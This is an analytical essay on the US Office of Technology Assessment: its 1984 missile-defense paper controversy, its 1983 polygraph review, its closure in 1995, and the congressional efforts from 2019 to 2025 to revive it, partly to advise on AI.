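On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for research into a defense that would eventually remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The resulting program was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which most people called "Star Wars". OTA expected questions from Congress and commissioned a background paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked for the agency and became secretary of defense three decades later. Senators Paul Tsongas, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, asked OTA to publish the paper before a hearing in April 1984.

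In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. A missile is an attractive target at that stage because it still carries all its warheads and is easier to damage than they are. But the engines burn for only three to five minutes, and the defense would have to work from space, over enemy territory.

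Carter then asked how the Soviet Union might respond. Studies for the Defense Department suggested that a large missile could burn out in less than a minute, at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometers, if its designers gave up about a quarter of the payload. This would leave much less time to hit the missile, and the atmosphere would block some of the beams. The Soviet Union could also attack the defensive satellites, build more missiles, or rely on bombers and cruise missiles, which the system would not stop.

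Nobody had yet built weapons that met the requirements, even in a laboratory. Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or of national policy. He was more cautious about weaker defenses, which might protect American missile silos, for example, but might also lead the Soviet Union to build defenses of its own. He left it to Congress to weigh those effects. But his conclusion about a perfect defense went beyond engineering to give advice on policy, which OTA normally avoided.

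The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", but OTA refused. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who sat on OTA's Board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the agency, and Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, asked the FBI to investigate it.

The most serious accusation was that Carter had published secrets. He had a high security clearance, and scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had briefed him on a laser that would be powered by a nuclear explosion. According to Warner, Carter and his OTA manager, Peter Sharfman, showed a draft to an Army official, who told them on April 10 that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. They apparently didn't ask either agency to clear the paper, which came out two weeks later.

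This was careless, but it does not prove that Carter revealed anything secret. Carter wrote that the important features of these weapons rested on well-known physics. The FBI did not investigate because neither the Board nor the executive agencies involved had asked it to. Warner, who believed the charge, reported that the Pentagon was reluctant to ask because it would have had to specify which passages were sensitive. Gregory Kunkle, a historian who used the Board's minutes, wrote in 1995 that the charges did not hold up. OTA and the Pentagon nevertheless began drafting a formal clearance procedure for later papers.

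Warner had a better case about how OTA managed the paper. It cost $29,700, which was $300 below the director's limit, and as a background paper it did not need the Board's approval. OTA sent it to the Board on a Monday, Pressler released it the next day, and Gibbons read large sections aloud at the Senate hearing on Wednesday. Commentators understandably took one consultant's paper for OTA's official verdict. Even the agency's advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied.

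Warner also complained that Carter had links to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program. The complaint has some merit, but the Heritage Foundation had itself published a case for space weapons that February.

### The longer reports, and how the findings held up

The Board had ordered a full assessment of missile defense in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put Carter on the advisory panel, along with an executive vice president of AT&T Bell Laboratories and a director from Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories. In its 1985 report, OTA reached much the same conclusion as Carter about a near-perfect defense, finding that the United States could not assure the survival of its population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. OTA gave far more space to partial defenses and the strategies that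 might justify building them.

A third report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), examined the technology in more detail. By then the Pentagon was considering a first system, and OTA estimated that it might destroy, at best, a modest fraction of the Soviet warheads in an attack. OTA also saw a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war, because its software would be enormous and nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

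These findings have held up well. More than 40 years after Carter's paper, no country has a defense that could stop a large nuclear attack, and the bomb-powered laser never became a weapon. Carter also expected directed-energy weapons to find other military uses, and lasers can now shoot down drones. Sharfman, who had supervised the paper and so had a stake in it, said in 1988 that its main findings had become "the conventional wisdom". Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, the Board's Republican vice chairman, still thought that OTA had wasted its time by serving as a "focal point for a lot of dissidents".

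The prediction has not been fully tested, because the Soviet Union collapsed before either country built the systems Carter described. It is also easier to predict that an extremely difficult project will not succeed soon than to answer many of the questions Congress asks, such as how quickly an ordinary technology will spread.

Although OTA was right, it had little control over the outcome, and Congress kept funding the program through the rest of the 1980s. According to Kunkle, OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterward. That is somewhat inconsistent with the two longer reports, which covered the same contentious subject at much greater length.

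### The polygraph review

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. Federal agencies gave about 7,000 of these tests in 1973 and 23,000 in 1982. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved to expand their use further, to screen employees with access to secrets and to find people who leaked them. Employees who refused could lose their security clearance. Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA to assess the scientific evidence.

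The Office of Technology Assessment spent nine months on *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a technical memorandum with a much narrower scope than a full assessment. The staff reviewed existing research and left out privacy, ethics and constitutional questions. They still had a panel of 12 advisers, including the president of a polygraph firm, a union official, and two psychologists, David Raskin and David Lykken, who were on opposite sides of the scientific dispute. People at the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American Polygraph Association and a civil liberties group supplied information or commented on drafts.

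OTA concluded that the polygraph had no single accuracy rate, because accuracy depended heavily on the examiner, the questions and the purpose of the test. Six earlier reviews had put average accuracy anywhere from 64% to 98%. In the 24 studies that OTA's staff found to meet their minimum standards, examiners correctly identified from about 35% to 100% of guilty people, depending on the study. Overall, the research suggested that in criminal investigations the polygraph did better than chance but made many errors.

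The evidence for screening was much thinner. OTA found only four studies, all with serious limitations, and none tested the uses the administration had proposed. The CIA and NSA believed that screening worked, and a 1980 survey for the director of central intelligence had rated the polygraph the most productive method of background investigation. OTA replied that usefulness is different from validity. A test may produce confessions because people fear it, even if the examiner cannot tell lying from nervousness.

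Screening has another problem, even with a very accurate test. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the polygraph is right 99% of the time. The leaker will almost certainly fail, but so will about 10 of the 999 innocent employees. Someone who fails therefore has only about a 9% chance of being guilty. The first row of the table uses this example from OTA. The other rows apply the same arithmetic to a less accurate test and to a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty.

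| 1,000 people tested | Accuracy | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, 1 guilty | 99% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Screening, 1 guilty | 90% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Suspects, 500 guilty | 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

This is probably the most useful part of the review. A member of Congress could understand it in a few minutes and apply it to almost any proposal to search a large population for a few offenders, and it does not depend on settling the dispute between Raskin and Lykken.

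In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences also questioned the polygraph's validity, particularly for screening job applicants. In October 2006, 23 years after OTA's review, the Energy Department stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and employees without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). The department said its new rules were more in line with the Academy's recommendations.

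OTA's review is usually associated with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. The Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants and workers, but lets them test a worker whom they reasonably suspect of a particular theft. OTA had made the same distinction between screening and investigating specific incidents five years earlier, and supporters of the ban could use its findings. OTA may well have helped the bill pass, but unions had also campaigned for a ban, and many states already had their own restrictions. The Act exempts the federal government, so it did not change the federal testing that the committee had asked OTA about.

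### What OTA wrote about artificial intelligence

In the 1980s, OTA treated AI mostly as a branch of computer research. Its 1985 report *Information Technology R&D* included AI as one of four case studies, along with computer architecture, software engineering and fiber optics. The main commercial AI products at the time were expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. Much of the political interest in AI came from competition with Japan, which had started a large national program to build more intelligent computers.

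The 1988 warning about missile defense software is closer to what Congress is debating now. It concerned a system that would have to make decisions too quickly for people to check, in conditions its builders could not reproduce in a test.

### Influence on Congress

OTA's supporters say it influenced many other laws. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the Center for Study of Responsive Law that argues for reviving the office, links a 1989 report on collision warnings for aircraft to a change in airline safety law. It also credits a 1994 report on the health risks of Kuwait's oil fires with helping bring about a 1998 law on medical care for Gulf War veterans. Houghton told the House that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation.

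In most of these cases, OTA published a report and Congress later acted on the same subject. That sequence is worth investigating, but it doesn't show what Congress would have done without the report. Four years passed between the Kuwait report and the veterans' law, which gave other people plenty of time to argue for the law.

Skeptics also had little evidence. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor and an early advocate of technology assessment, said in 1984 that OTA seemed to make relatively little difference. He blamed the White House, which had let its own scientific advice decay. Norman had pointed out in 1977 that OTA had produced more than 40 reports, but no one had carefully examined whether they were influential, or even good.

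The missile defense and polygraph studies are only two of about 750 OTA publications, and people remember them partly for the controversies around them, so they are not enough to judge the office by. They do show that accurate analysis did not always change what the government did. OTA was largely right about missile defense, but Congress kept funding the program. It was also right about polygraph screening, but federal agencies kept using it for decades. Some of OTA's influence would also have left no record, for instance if a committee's staff dropped a bad clause after a phone call with the office.

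The two studies are better evidence about how to run such an office. Much of the trouble over Carter's paper came from doubt about whether he spoke for himself, for OTA or for Congress. Under the 2022 and 2023 bills, quick responses would go out without the Board's approval, as his paper did. If the new office works the same way, it will need a simple rule about whose view a quick response represents, and its director should probably not read one aloud at a hearing.

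## The closure of 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in four decades. Newt Gingrich of Georgia, who became Speaker, had campaigned on the Contract with America, which did not mention OTA but promised to cut the staff of House committees by a third. In December the Senate's Republicans endorsed wider cuts, meant to reduce Congress's own spending by $200 million. By June 1995 they were on record in favor of eliminating OTA, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a report from AIP's science policy news service, FYI.

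### The votes

Ron Packard, a California Republican, ran the House subcommittee that writes Congress's own budget. In June he brought a bill to the floor with no money for OTA. Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called this one of the bill's "most ill-considered cuts" and proposed to restore the funding (Fazio, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996*, 1995). Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had long defended OTA, then amended Fazio's proposal so that it would keep a smaller office inside CRS, with $15 million instead of $22 million.

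The House agreed to Houghton's change on June 21 but then rejected the amended proposal by a single vote. Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ignoring two Democrats who were still trying to vote. The next day the majority leader, Dick Armey, defended the procedure but admitted that many Republicans on Houghton's side felt "their victory had been snatched from them", and the House voted again. In the debate, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), Packard warned that the Speaker "very strongly" opposed the proposal and that it would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress, leaving a quarter of the library's new holdings uncataloged. The proposal passed anyway, with the support of about 30 Republicans.

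In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to spare the Library by finding the $15 million elsewhere. He proposed cutting GAO by 1.92% and the accounts that pay for printing and the Capitol's buildings by 1.12%. Connie Mack of Florida, Packard's counterpart in the Senate, moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote. The motion passed 54 to 45. Republicans held 54 seats, but Republican senators Charles Grassley, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens had just spoken for OTA. If they voted as they spoke, at least three Democrats must have voted to table the amendment.

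| Date in 1995 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 21 | House: shrink OTA to $15 million and move it into CRS | 228–201 in favor |
| June 21 | House: add the smaller office to the bill | 213–214 against |
| June 22 | House: the same question again | 220–204 in favor |
| July 20 | Senate: table the Hollings amendment | 54–45 in favor |
| July 27 | Conference committee | Close OTA |

Negotiators from the two chambers therefore started with $15 million in the House bill and nothing in the Senate's. AIP's FYI noted that they would normally look for a middle ground. But Packard, who was responsible for defending the House's funding for OTA, had already promised to "fight to shut it down in conference". On July 27 the conference agreed to close the office. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from COSSA, an association of social scientists, reports that the negotiators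 accepted the view of Senator Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury".

OTA closed at the end of September. President Clinton had threatened to veto the first bill if Congress funded itself before settling the rest of the government's budget. The cut did not become law until November 19, in a second bill, the U.S. Congress' *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995).

### What Congress saved

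Packard gave the figures in September, during the House debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Conference Report on H.R. 1854, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). Closing OTA saved $22 million in a bill of $2.18 billion, or about 1% of Congress's budget and 11% of the bill's $205.7 million cut to it. The saving was smaller in the first year because the shutdown cost money. Packard gave that cost as both $3.6 million and $6.1 million, without explaining the difference.

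Part of the shutdown money went to severance pay for the staff, 203 people by Mack's count. Congress also told the Architect of the Capitol, who runs its buildings, to propose how to transfer OTA's records and property to Congress's other support agencies, according to the summary in Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 461*. Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists keep OTA's publications online. Sternberg reports in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, doubted that Congress could get the same advice anywhere else.

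### The charge of bias

Gingrich still defended the closure a quarter of a century later. In an email to Cahlink for *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (2019), he called OTA a "staff driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal democrats" that often gave Congress bad advice. Jerry Taylor, who as a young man at the libertarian Cato Institute worked on plans to dismantle agencies like OTA, told Cahlink that conservatives were "out gunning for it" because they disliked hearing experts disagree with their sometimes "dodgy ideas". *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (Mika, 2012) quotes a similar accusation that Bruce Bartlett, an economist who had worked in the Reagan White House, made against Gingrich in 2011. Taylor is probably the best witness of the three, since he was admitting fault in an effort he had joined.

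Hardly any of this came up in public in 1995. In the Senate debate of July 20, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), three senators argued at length for closing OTA, and none of them accused it of bias. Reid said it did "fine work", and Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, called it a good agency. Mack mainly complained that it had grown too large and studied subjects, such as national health spending, that had little to do with technology.

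Hatch and Stevens, who had both criticized OTA during the missile defense dispute, now wanted to keep it. Edward Kennedy recalled that two months earlier Republican senators had cited OTA's finding that caps on damages reduce the costs of medical malpractice. Kennedy had been on the other side of that debate but did not dispute OTA's impartiality.

A politician who thinks an agency is biased may not say so in front of colleagues who like it, since it is much easier to argue that the agency duplicates others. But the belief that OTA was biased seems to have been common in only part of the Republican party, and it mattered because that part included the Speaker.

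Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), published in the liberal magazine *The American Prospect*, puts nearly all the blame on Gingrich and the conservative movement. Moran argues that OTA was a "resounding success" that infuriated the movement, and that Gingrich closed the office as part of the Contract with America. The conference is good evidence for this account, because a majority of the House had voted to keep a smaller office and Republican negotiators agreed to drop it.

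The rest of the record fits less well, because support for cuts extended beyond conservatives. Reid, who had run the Senate subcommittee for six years, joined Mack's motion to table. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, voted for the smaller office but praised the House bill in *Congressional Reform* (1995) and counted the reductions at OTA and GAO among its "worthwhile reforms".

### A cut that voters could see

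Republicans planned to ask the whole country to accept lower spending, and many thought Congress should go first. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico said it was important to "set an example". Closing an agency would set a better example than trimming one. Reid argued that Congress could no longer keep three Cadillacs in the garage, meaning OTA, GAO and CRS, and that spreading the cuts would leave several agencies working badly. Hollings, who opposed the closure, complained that his colleagues wanted "a Brownie point" for their next campaigns.

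The figures support Hollings, whose amendment took $15 million for OTA from other accounts and so would not have raised the bill's total cost. The final bill was also $114.7 million below the legal ceiling Congress had set for it, a margin more than five times OTA's budget. The Republicans' own $200 million target was tighter. They beat it by only $5.7 million, so to add $15 million for OTA and still meet it, they would have had to cut something else, as Hollings proposed.

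OTA's defenders also claimed that it paid for itself. Grassley credited it with saving $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, about 17 times its annual budget. He credited it with saving another $60 billion because Congress gave a synthetic fuels program $20 billion instead of $80 billion after OTA testified that the larger sum was too high. OTA's testimony was probably not the only reason for that cut. But even a quarter of the claimed savings on computers would have covered OTA's budget for about four years.

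The wish for a visible cut therefore explains the closure better than the need for money does. But it does not explain why Congress chose to close OTA, while GAO lost $75 million in the same bill and stayed open.

### Duplication and delay

According to the Congressional Research Service, a central claim of OTA's critics in 1995 was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Bennett granted that anyone who looked at OTA alone would keep it, but argued that the Library of Congress and GAO had built up their own ability to study technology while OTA was operating. Reid added that GAO employed scientists and called in outside panels, just as OTA did.

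Grassley replied that only 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, against 58% at OTA, and that GAO relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies. Under the bill, GAO was also to shrink by a quarter over two years, so Congress was asking it to take on new work with far fewer people. If OTA had been redundant, somebody else should have been doing assessments in 1996, but GAO did not publish its first trial technology assessment until 2002.

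Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, told Cahlink that OTA's reports were often "irrelevant" because Congress had moved on. For example, in the early 1990s OTA published a report on energy about six months after Congress had passed a sweeping energy bill. Walker thought the report contained some better options than the new law did, so it could have been useful if it had come out earlier.

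The three senators who argued against OTA in July 1995 did not complain about late reports. Its defenders had examples of it working quickly. After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City that April, OTA's staff were able to brief members within days because it had published two reports on technology against terrorism in 1991 and 1992. A study that misses one bill may still be ready in time for a later one. Still, Hatch conceded that OTA's main purpose was "not to do studies for immediate use by the Congress". Members who needed an answer within the week would naturally have valued other agencies more.

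### Too few members who needed it

Reid's most effective point may have been that CRS had produced 11,000 reports in the previous year, while OTA had produced 50. These were very different products, and many of the CRS reports were probably short. But Reid also said that senators' staffs depended on CRS and "did not depend on the Office of Technology Assessment".

Both Reid and Mack brought up the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress had canceled in 1993 after a long fight. It was perhaps the largest scientific question Congress had faced in years, and OTA had not written a report on it. Hollings answered that the committee chairs favored the project, did not want a study, and so never asked for one (Congressional Record, 1995). That explanation clears OTA's staff of blame, but it is a serious criticism of the office's design, because the members who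 most needed a skeptical study had no right to request it.

The list of defenders also suggests that OTA had a narrow base of support. Nine senators spoke or submitted statements for it that day, and at least five of them had served on its Board. Stevens, a Board member for 18 years, had obtained four studies of Alaska's problems, including one on sanitation in remote villages and one on shipping the state's fresh water to California. A senator who had never sat on the Board or led a committee might not have obtained any.

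Goldman's essay for the Federation of American Scientists bases its explanation on this lack of demand. It uses Cash and colleagues' theory of salience, credibility and legitimacy. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision somebody faces, credible if the evidence and reasoning are technically sound, and legitimate if people with opposing interests believe the process treated them fairly.

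OTA's history has several examples of the trade-offs the group described in 2003, in which improving one quality weakens another. When senators placed their own aides in the office in the 1970s, OTA became more relevant to those senators but less legitimate to everyone else. Review by dozens of outsiders made reports more credible but delayed them. OTA's refusal to recommend policies reassured both parties but left some members, like George Brown, wishing for clearer advice.

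Goldman's explanation has two problems. First, it is a little too easy to apply after the fact, since almost any office that closes can be said to have lacked salience. Testing it requires a measure of demand from before the closure, and the obvious one is evidence against it, since Hollings said OTA received far more requests than it could accept. Second, OTA came close to surviving. It won a majority in the House, and Mack's motion would have failed if five senators had switched sides.

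Goldman could reply that representatives may vote for an office without needing it. Most of the 220 who voted for OTA in June lost little when the conference ignored them. If their staffs had been calling OTA every week, the negotiators might have met more resistance.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, explains this position by treating OTA's neutrality as a strategy for survival. An expert who works for a president answers to one person and may do well by supporting that person's policies. OTA answered to many committees and two parties, either of which might control its budget after the next election, so taking sides was dangerous. The strategy worked for some time. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found in 1991 that both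 parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm positions.

Few members of Congress will defend an agency that never helps them win an argument. Neutrality alone cannot explain the closure, though, because the Congressional Research Service also avoids taking sides and was not closed. Bimber, quoted by Cato Unbound, adds that OTA's role was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies".

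No vote in Congress ever had to wait for a report from OTA, but CBO, Congress's budget office, had a formal role in legislation. Earlier in 1995 Congress had passed a law that let members object to bills imposing costs of more than $50 million on state and local governments. CBO had to estimate whether a bill exceeded that threshold, and the law would not have worked without it. Congress therefore gave CBO another $1.1 million and 13 more staff in the same bill that closed OTA.

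These explanations fit together fairly well. The wish for a visible cut meant something had to be eliminated, and OTA was the obvious choice because few members relied on it from week to week. The Speaker's hostility helps explain why a majority in the House was not enough to save it. Duplication was a useful argument for closing OTA, but it seems to me the weakest explanation of why it closed.

### What a new design could change

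Delay is the easiest of these problems to fix. The 2026 bill's two-week deadline directly addresses Walker's complaint, and the older bills would also have let the office share early findings. If Cash and colleagues are right, the office will lose some credibility by working this fast, and it will need a stock of finished work to draw on, as OTA had after Oklahoma City.

The office's design can also increase demand for its work. If any member could request a study, as under the 2022 and 2023 bills, an opponent of a project like the super collider could at least ask for one. But most of the 541 potential requesters might still not need the office. A formal role like CBO's, which the older bills did not propose, would protect it better. Congress could, for instance, require the office to write a short technical note before the House votes on any bill that sets a standard for AI systems. The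 parties would then fight over the notes' contents, which might weaken the office's legitimacy.

The charge of duplication will be harder to answer than it was in 1995, because GAO now has a team that does technology assessments. A small, separate office will also always be tempting to cut. Houghton's plan to put OTA inside CRS would have made it less conspicuous but somewhat less independent. The 2026 bill would instead restore a separate office, starting with a much smaller budget than OTA had.

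A bill can do little about hostility from party leaders. Rules that balance the two parties' requests may persuade some skeptics, but OTA's Board was already split evenly between the parties. That balance mattered less in 1995 than the fact that Packard and Mack, who chaired the two subcommittees in charge of OTA's budget, both wanted to abolish the agency.

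## Attempts to restore the office, 2019 to 2025

Supporters of OTA have tried to bring it back by requesting funding under the 1972 Act and by trying to pass a bill that updates the Act. The appropriations committees decide on the funding, while other committees handle the bill.

Both methods were used before 2019. In 2001 Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, introduced a bill with 87 cosponsors that would have authorized $20 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's history of OTA. That bill and a second one in 2003 died in committee. Holt and later Mark Takano then tried amendments on the House floor. Most would have provided only $2.5 million, and each would have taken the money from an account for Congress's buildings. The House rejected five of them between 2011 and 2018, including one in 2016 by 179 votes to 223.

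### The $6 million of 2019

In 2019 Democrats had just won the House, and Tim Ryan of Ohio chaired the subcommittee that writes Congress's own budget, so supporters did not have to take money from another account. The subcommittee's bill for fiscal year 2020 included $6 million to reopen OTA under what the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Fiscal Year 2020 Bill At-a-Glance* called its "existing authorization", meaning the rules of 1972.

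The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on May 1, and the full committee did so on May 9 by 28 votes to 22, according to *Legislative Branch*, the Congressional Research Service's report on that year's appropriations. The Republicans' main challenge in the full committee was to $29 million in late additions for the House and the Capitol's buildings. It would not have changed OTA's $6 million, which was only about 0.15% of the bill.

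The bill then ran into a dispute about members' pay. Since 2009 Congress had regularly used its own spending bill to block an automatic raise for members, but this time the drafters left that provision out. Anthony Brindisi, a New York Democrat from a district that Donald Trump had carried, offered an amendment to restore it. On June 10, according to Roll Call's *Fight over pay raise for Congress causes Democrats to pull spending bill* (2019), Democratic leaders pulled the bill from a larger package that was about to reach the floor. Steny Hoyer, the majority leader, did not want to expose members from "tough districts" to the debate. Two weeks later he admitted to reporters that "we don't have the votes" for the raise, about $4,500 a year (The Washington Times, 2019).

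The House therefore never voted on the $6 million. CRS's history of OTA calls the bill "House-passed", but CRS's appropriations report lists no House vote.

The Senate's appropriations committee approved its own bill on September 26, by 31 votes to none, without money for OTA. Congress had commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration the year before to review the technical advice lawmakers receive, and the committee wanted to wait for the results. The review came out on November 14 and recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and adding a small advisory office. The final law, enacted on December 20, included no money for OTA.

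The pay dispute was bad luck, but it probably did not decide the outcome. In 1995 the House voted for $15 million, and its negotiators still gave it up. In 2019 the House's position was weaker, and the Senate had a respectable reason to wait. A shortage of money explains very little of the outcome, because the same law raised Congress's budget by $202.8 million and GAO's by about $40 million.

A year later the House and Senate Appropriations Committees acknowledged in *Division I* (2020), their joint statement on the next spending law, that members needed timely expert help with "high-tech issues". The committees accepted much of what OTA's supporters said about the problem, but instead of reviving the office, they gave CRS and GAO extra money to hire for their science and technology teams.

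### The modernization committee

In July 2019, while the spending bill was stalled, the House's temporary, bipartisan Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress unanimously recommended "reestablishing and restructuring an improved Office of Technology Assessment". This was one of 24 recommended reforms, according to *R Street Applauds Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress Recommendations*, in which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, singled it out for praise. The committee also suggested renaming the office the Congressional Technology & Innovation Lab, according to Brookings' *Congress should revive the Office of Technology Assessment*.

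The select committee could not turn its recommendations into law. On March 10, 2020, the House passed a resolution to carry out many of them, but it left out the one on OTA. CRS does not explain the omission. One possible reason is that a resolution of this kind binds only the House, whereas OTA belongs to both chambers. The House could still have endorsed the idea in principle. Bill Foster had introduced resolutions in 2016 and 2018 asking it to do so, but both had died in committee.

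The unanimous vote shows that Republicans who spent time on the question could agree to a revised office. It is weaker evidence of how much they wanted one, since a member can accept one item on a list of 24 without planning to work for it.

### The requests of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 Takano asked the House subcommittee for $6 million again. By then Republicans controlled the House and David Valadao of California chaired the subcommittee. *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (Takano, 2024) also asked the subcommittee to order a follow-up to the 2019 review if it would not fund OTA. The new study would cover which gaps CRS and GAO had closed, how to coordinate the two agencies better, and whether GAO's science team should have its own authorization in law.

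The request was sensible because the 2019 review was almost five years old and both agencies had changed. But it also gave the subcommittee an easy way to turn down the $6 million. The previous study had already given senators a reason to wait, and another could have given them one for several more years.

Takano told the subcommittee that the 2019 funding had passed "out of committee by voice vote". That was true only of the subcommittee; in the full committee, 22 members voted against the bill. Supporters have since repeated the claim, which overstates how broad the support was in 2019.

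In July 2024 the House rejected its bill to fund Congress by 205 votes to 213. Roll Call's *Legislative Branch spending bill defeated in House* (2024) reports that some Republicans disliked the overall increase in spending and others objected to a provision blocking a pay raise. The 2019 bill had stalled because it lacked such a provision. Both times, disputes unrelated to technology would have held up any money for OTA.

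On May 2, 2025, 34 House Democrats and no Republicans signed a letter to Valadao and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Adriano Espaillat, asking for $6 million for fiscal 2026. The sum had not changed in six years, although inflation had reduced its value by about a fifth. Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, an article in a newspaper that favors the office, names five signers as new to the cause, but two of them, Jan Schakowsky and Eleanor Holmes Norton, had sponsored the 2022 bill.

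On June 23, however, the subcommittee took up a Republican bill that would cut GAO's budget. *Democrats Expose How Legislative Branch Funding Bill Aids and Abets Trump* (2025), from House Appropriations Committee Democrats, accused the bill of "gutting" GAO. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute and has long advocated a new technology office, told Duffany that the cut would be 49%. Two days later GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the agency would have to curtail its investment in science and technology. Members ready to cut GAO's budget by about half were very unlikely to fund a second agency.

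### The three bills

Senators introduced companions to the first and third of Takano's bills. The sponsor totals in the table include the member who led each bill, and the committees and last actions come from LegiScan.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | Majority in that chamber | Committee | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4426 | September 19, 2019 | 51 Democrats, 1 Republican | Democratic | House Administration | Referred the same day |
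| S. 2509 | September 19, 2019 | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Republican | Senate Rules and Administration | Referred the same day |
| H.R. 6573 | February 2, 2022 | 32 Democrats | Democratic | House Administration | Referred the same day |
| H.R. 5055 | July 27, 2023 | 11 Democrats | Republican | House Administration | Referred the same day |
| S. 2618 | July 27, 2023 | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Democratic | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Referred the same day |

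All the Republican support for the Senate bills came from Thom Tillis, though they look more bipartisan than the House bills. Tillis led the 2019 bill with Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii (Congressional Record, 2019). Ben Ray Luján led the 2023 bill, with Tillis as second sponsor. In both years the lead sponsor belonged to the party that controlled the Senate, which was probably deliberate and gave the bill a slightly better chance. Elise Stefanik was the only Republican among the House sponsors.

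Tillis and the Democrats gave somewhat different reasons for restoring the office. In a joint announcement from the Office of Senator Thom Tillis (2019), he said it would help Congress with data privacy, energy independence, and "American innovation and entrepreneurship". Hirono stressed that it would be more accountable to members than OTA had been, and Foster mentioned social media's role in elections. The announcement also described the House's $6 million as "money well-spent", but a week later the Senate committee left the funding out.

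By 2023 AI had become the main argument for reviving the office. In *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*, from the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, Takano warned that generative AI could change how people work and live. Members were hearing far more about AI than in 2019, but growing concern about it evidently did not turn into support for the office. The House bill had only 11 sponsors, down from 52 in 2019, though Takano's group may have put less effort into collecting names for a bill that a Republican House was unlikely to take up.

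On December 5, 2019, the House science committee held a hearing on Congress's options for technical advice, published as *Experts Needed* (2019). The bill was before a different committee, which took no recorded action on it.

### Doubts, and the replies to them

Few members of Congress attacked these proposals in public. The most senior doubter in 2019 was Jaime Herrera Beutler of Washington, the top Republican on Ryan's subcommittee. She told Cahlink that she would rather wait for the Academy's review, and complained that "we keep adding, adding, adding" to the cost of government. Other Republican appropriators suggested that expanding scientific work at GAO might be better.

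The complaint about cost is weak if it concerns only the $6 million, but the House committee called that sum "initial funding", and an office of OTA's old size would cost far more.

GAO has since argued that Congress does not need another agency. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany in 2025 that its science team could meet "almost any congressional S&T need". GAO has an obvious interest in saying so, because it would lose work to a new office. But the claim also had some basis, because GAO had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019.

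In reply, the House committee argued in 2019 that GAO's structure and culture limited how far it could copy OTA. Takano, also a supporter, praised GAO and CRS in 2024 but said gaps remained. Both replies are plausible, but neither the committee nor Takano identified a question that Congress got wrong because only GAO was available to answer it.

The cuts to GAO proposed in 2025 gave supporters of reviving OTA a better argument. GAO's science team could be a reason not to revive OTA only if Congress kept funding the team, and the House majority was proposing to cut much of GAO's budget. Schuman wanted an independent office with its own budget line, which would protect it from a general cut to GAO. But Congress can also easily eliminate a separate line, as it did with OTA's in 1995.

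Newt Gingrich objected for a different reason, telling Cahlink that members could get advice directly from scientists and that any of them could contact any Nobel Prize winner in the country. This is true, but two members who call two laureates may well get different answers, and neither laureate is likely to know how to draft a bill. Jon Peha, a former chief technologist of the Federal Communications Commission who once worked for a House committee, argued in Duffany's article that members need "a shared understanding" of the facts before they disagree about priorities.

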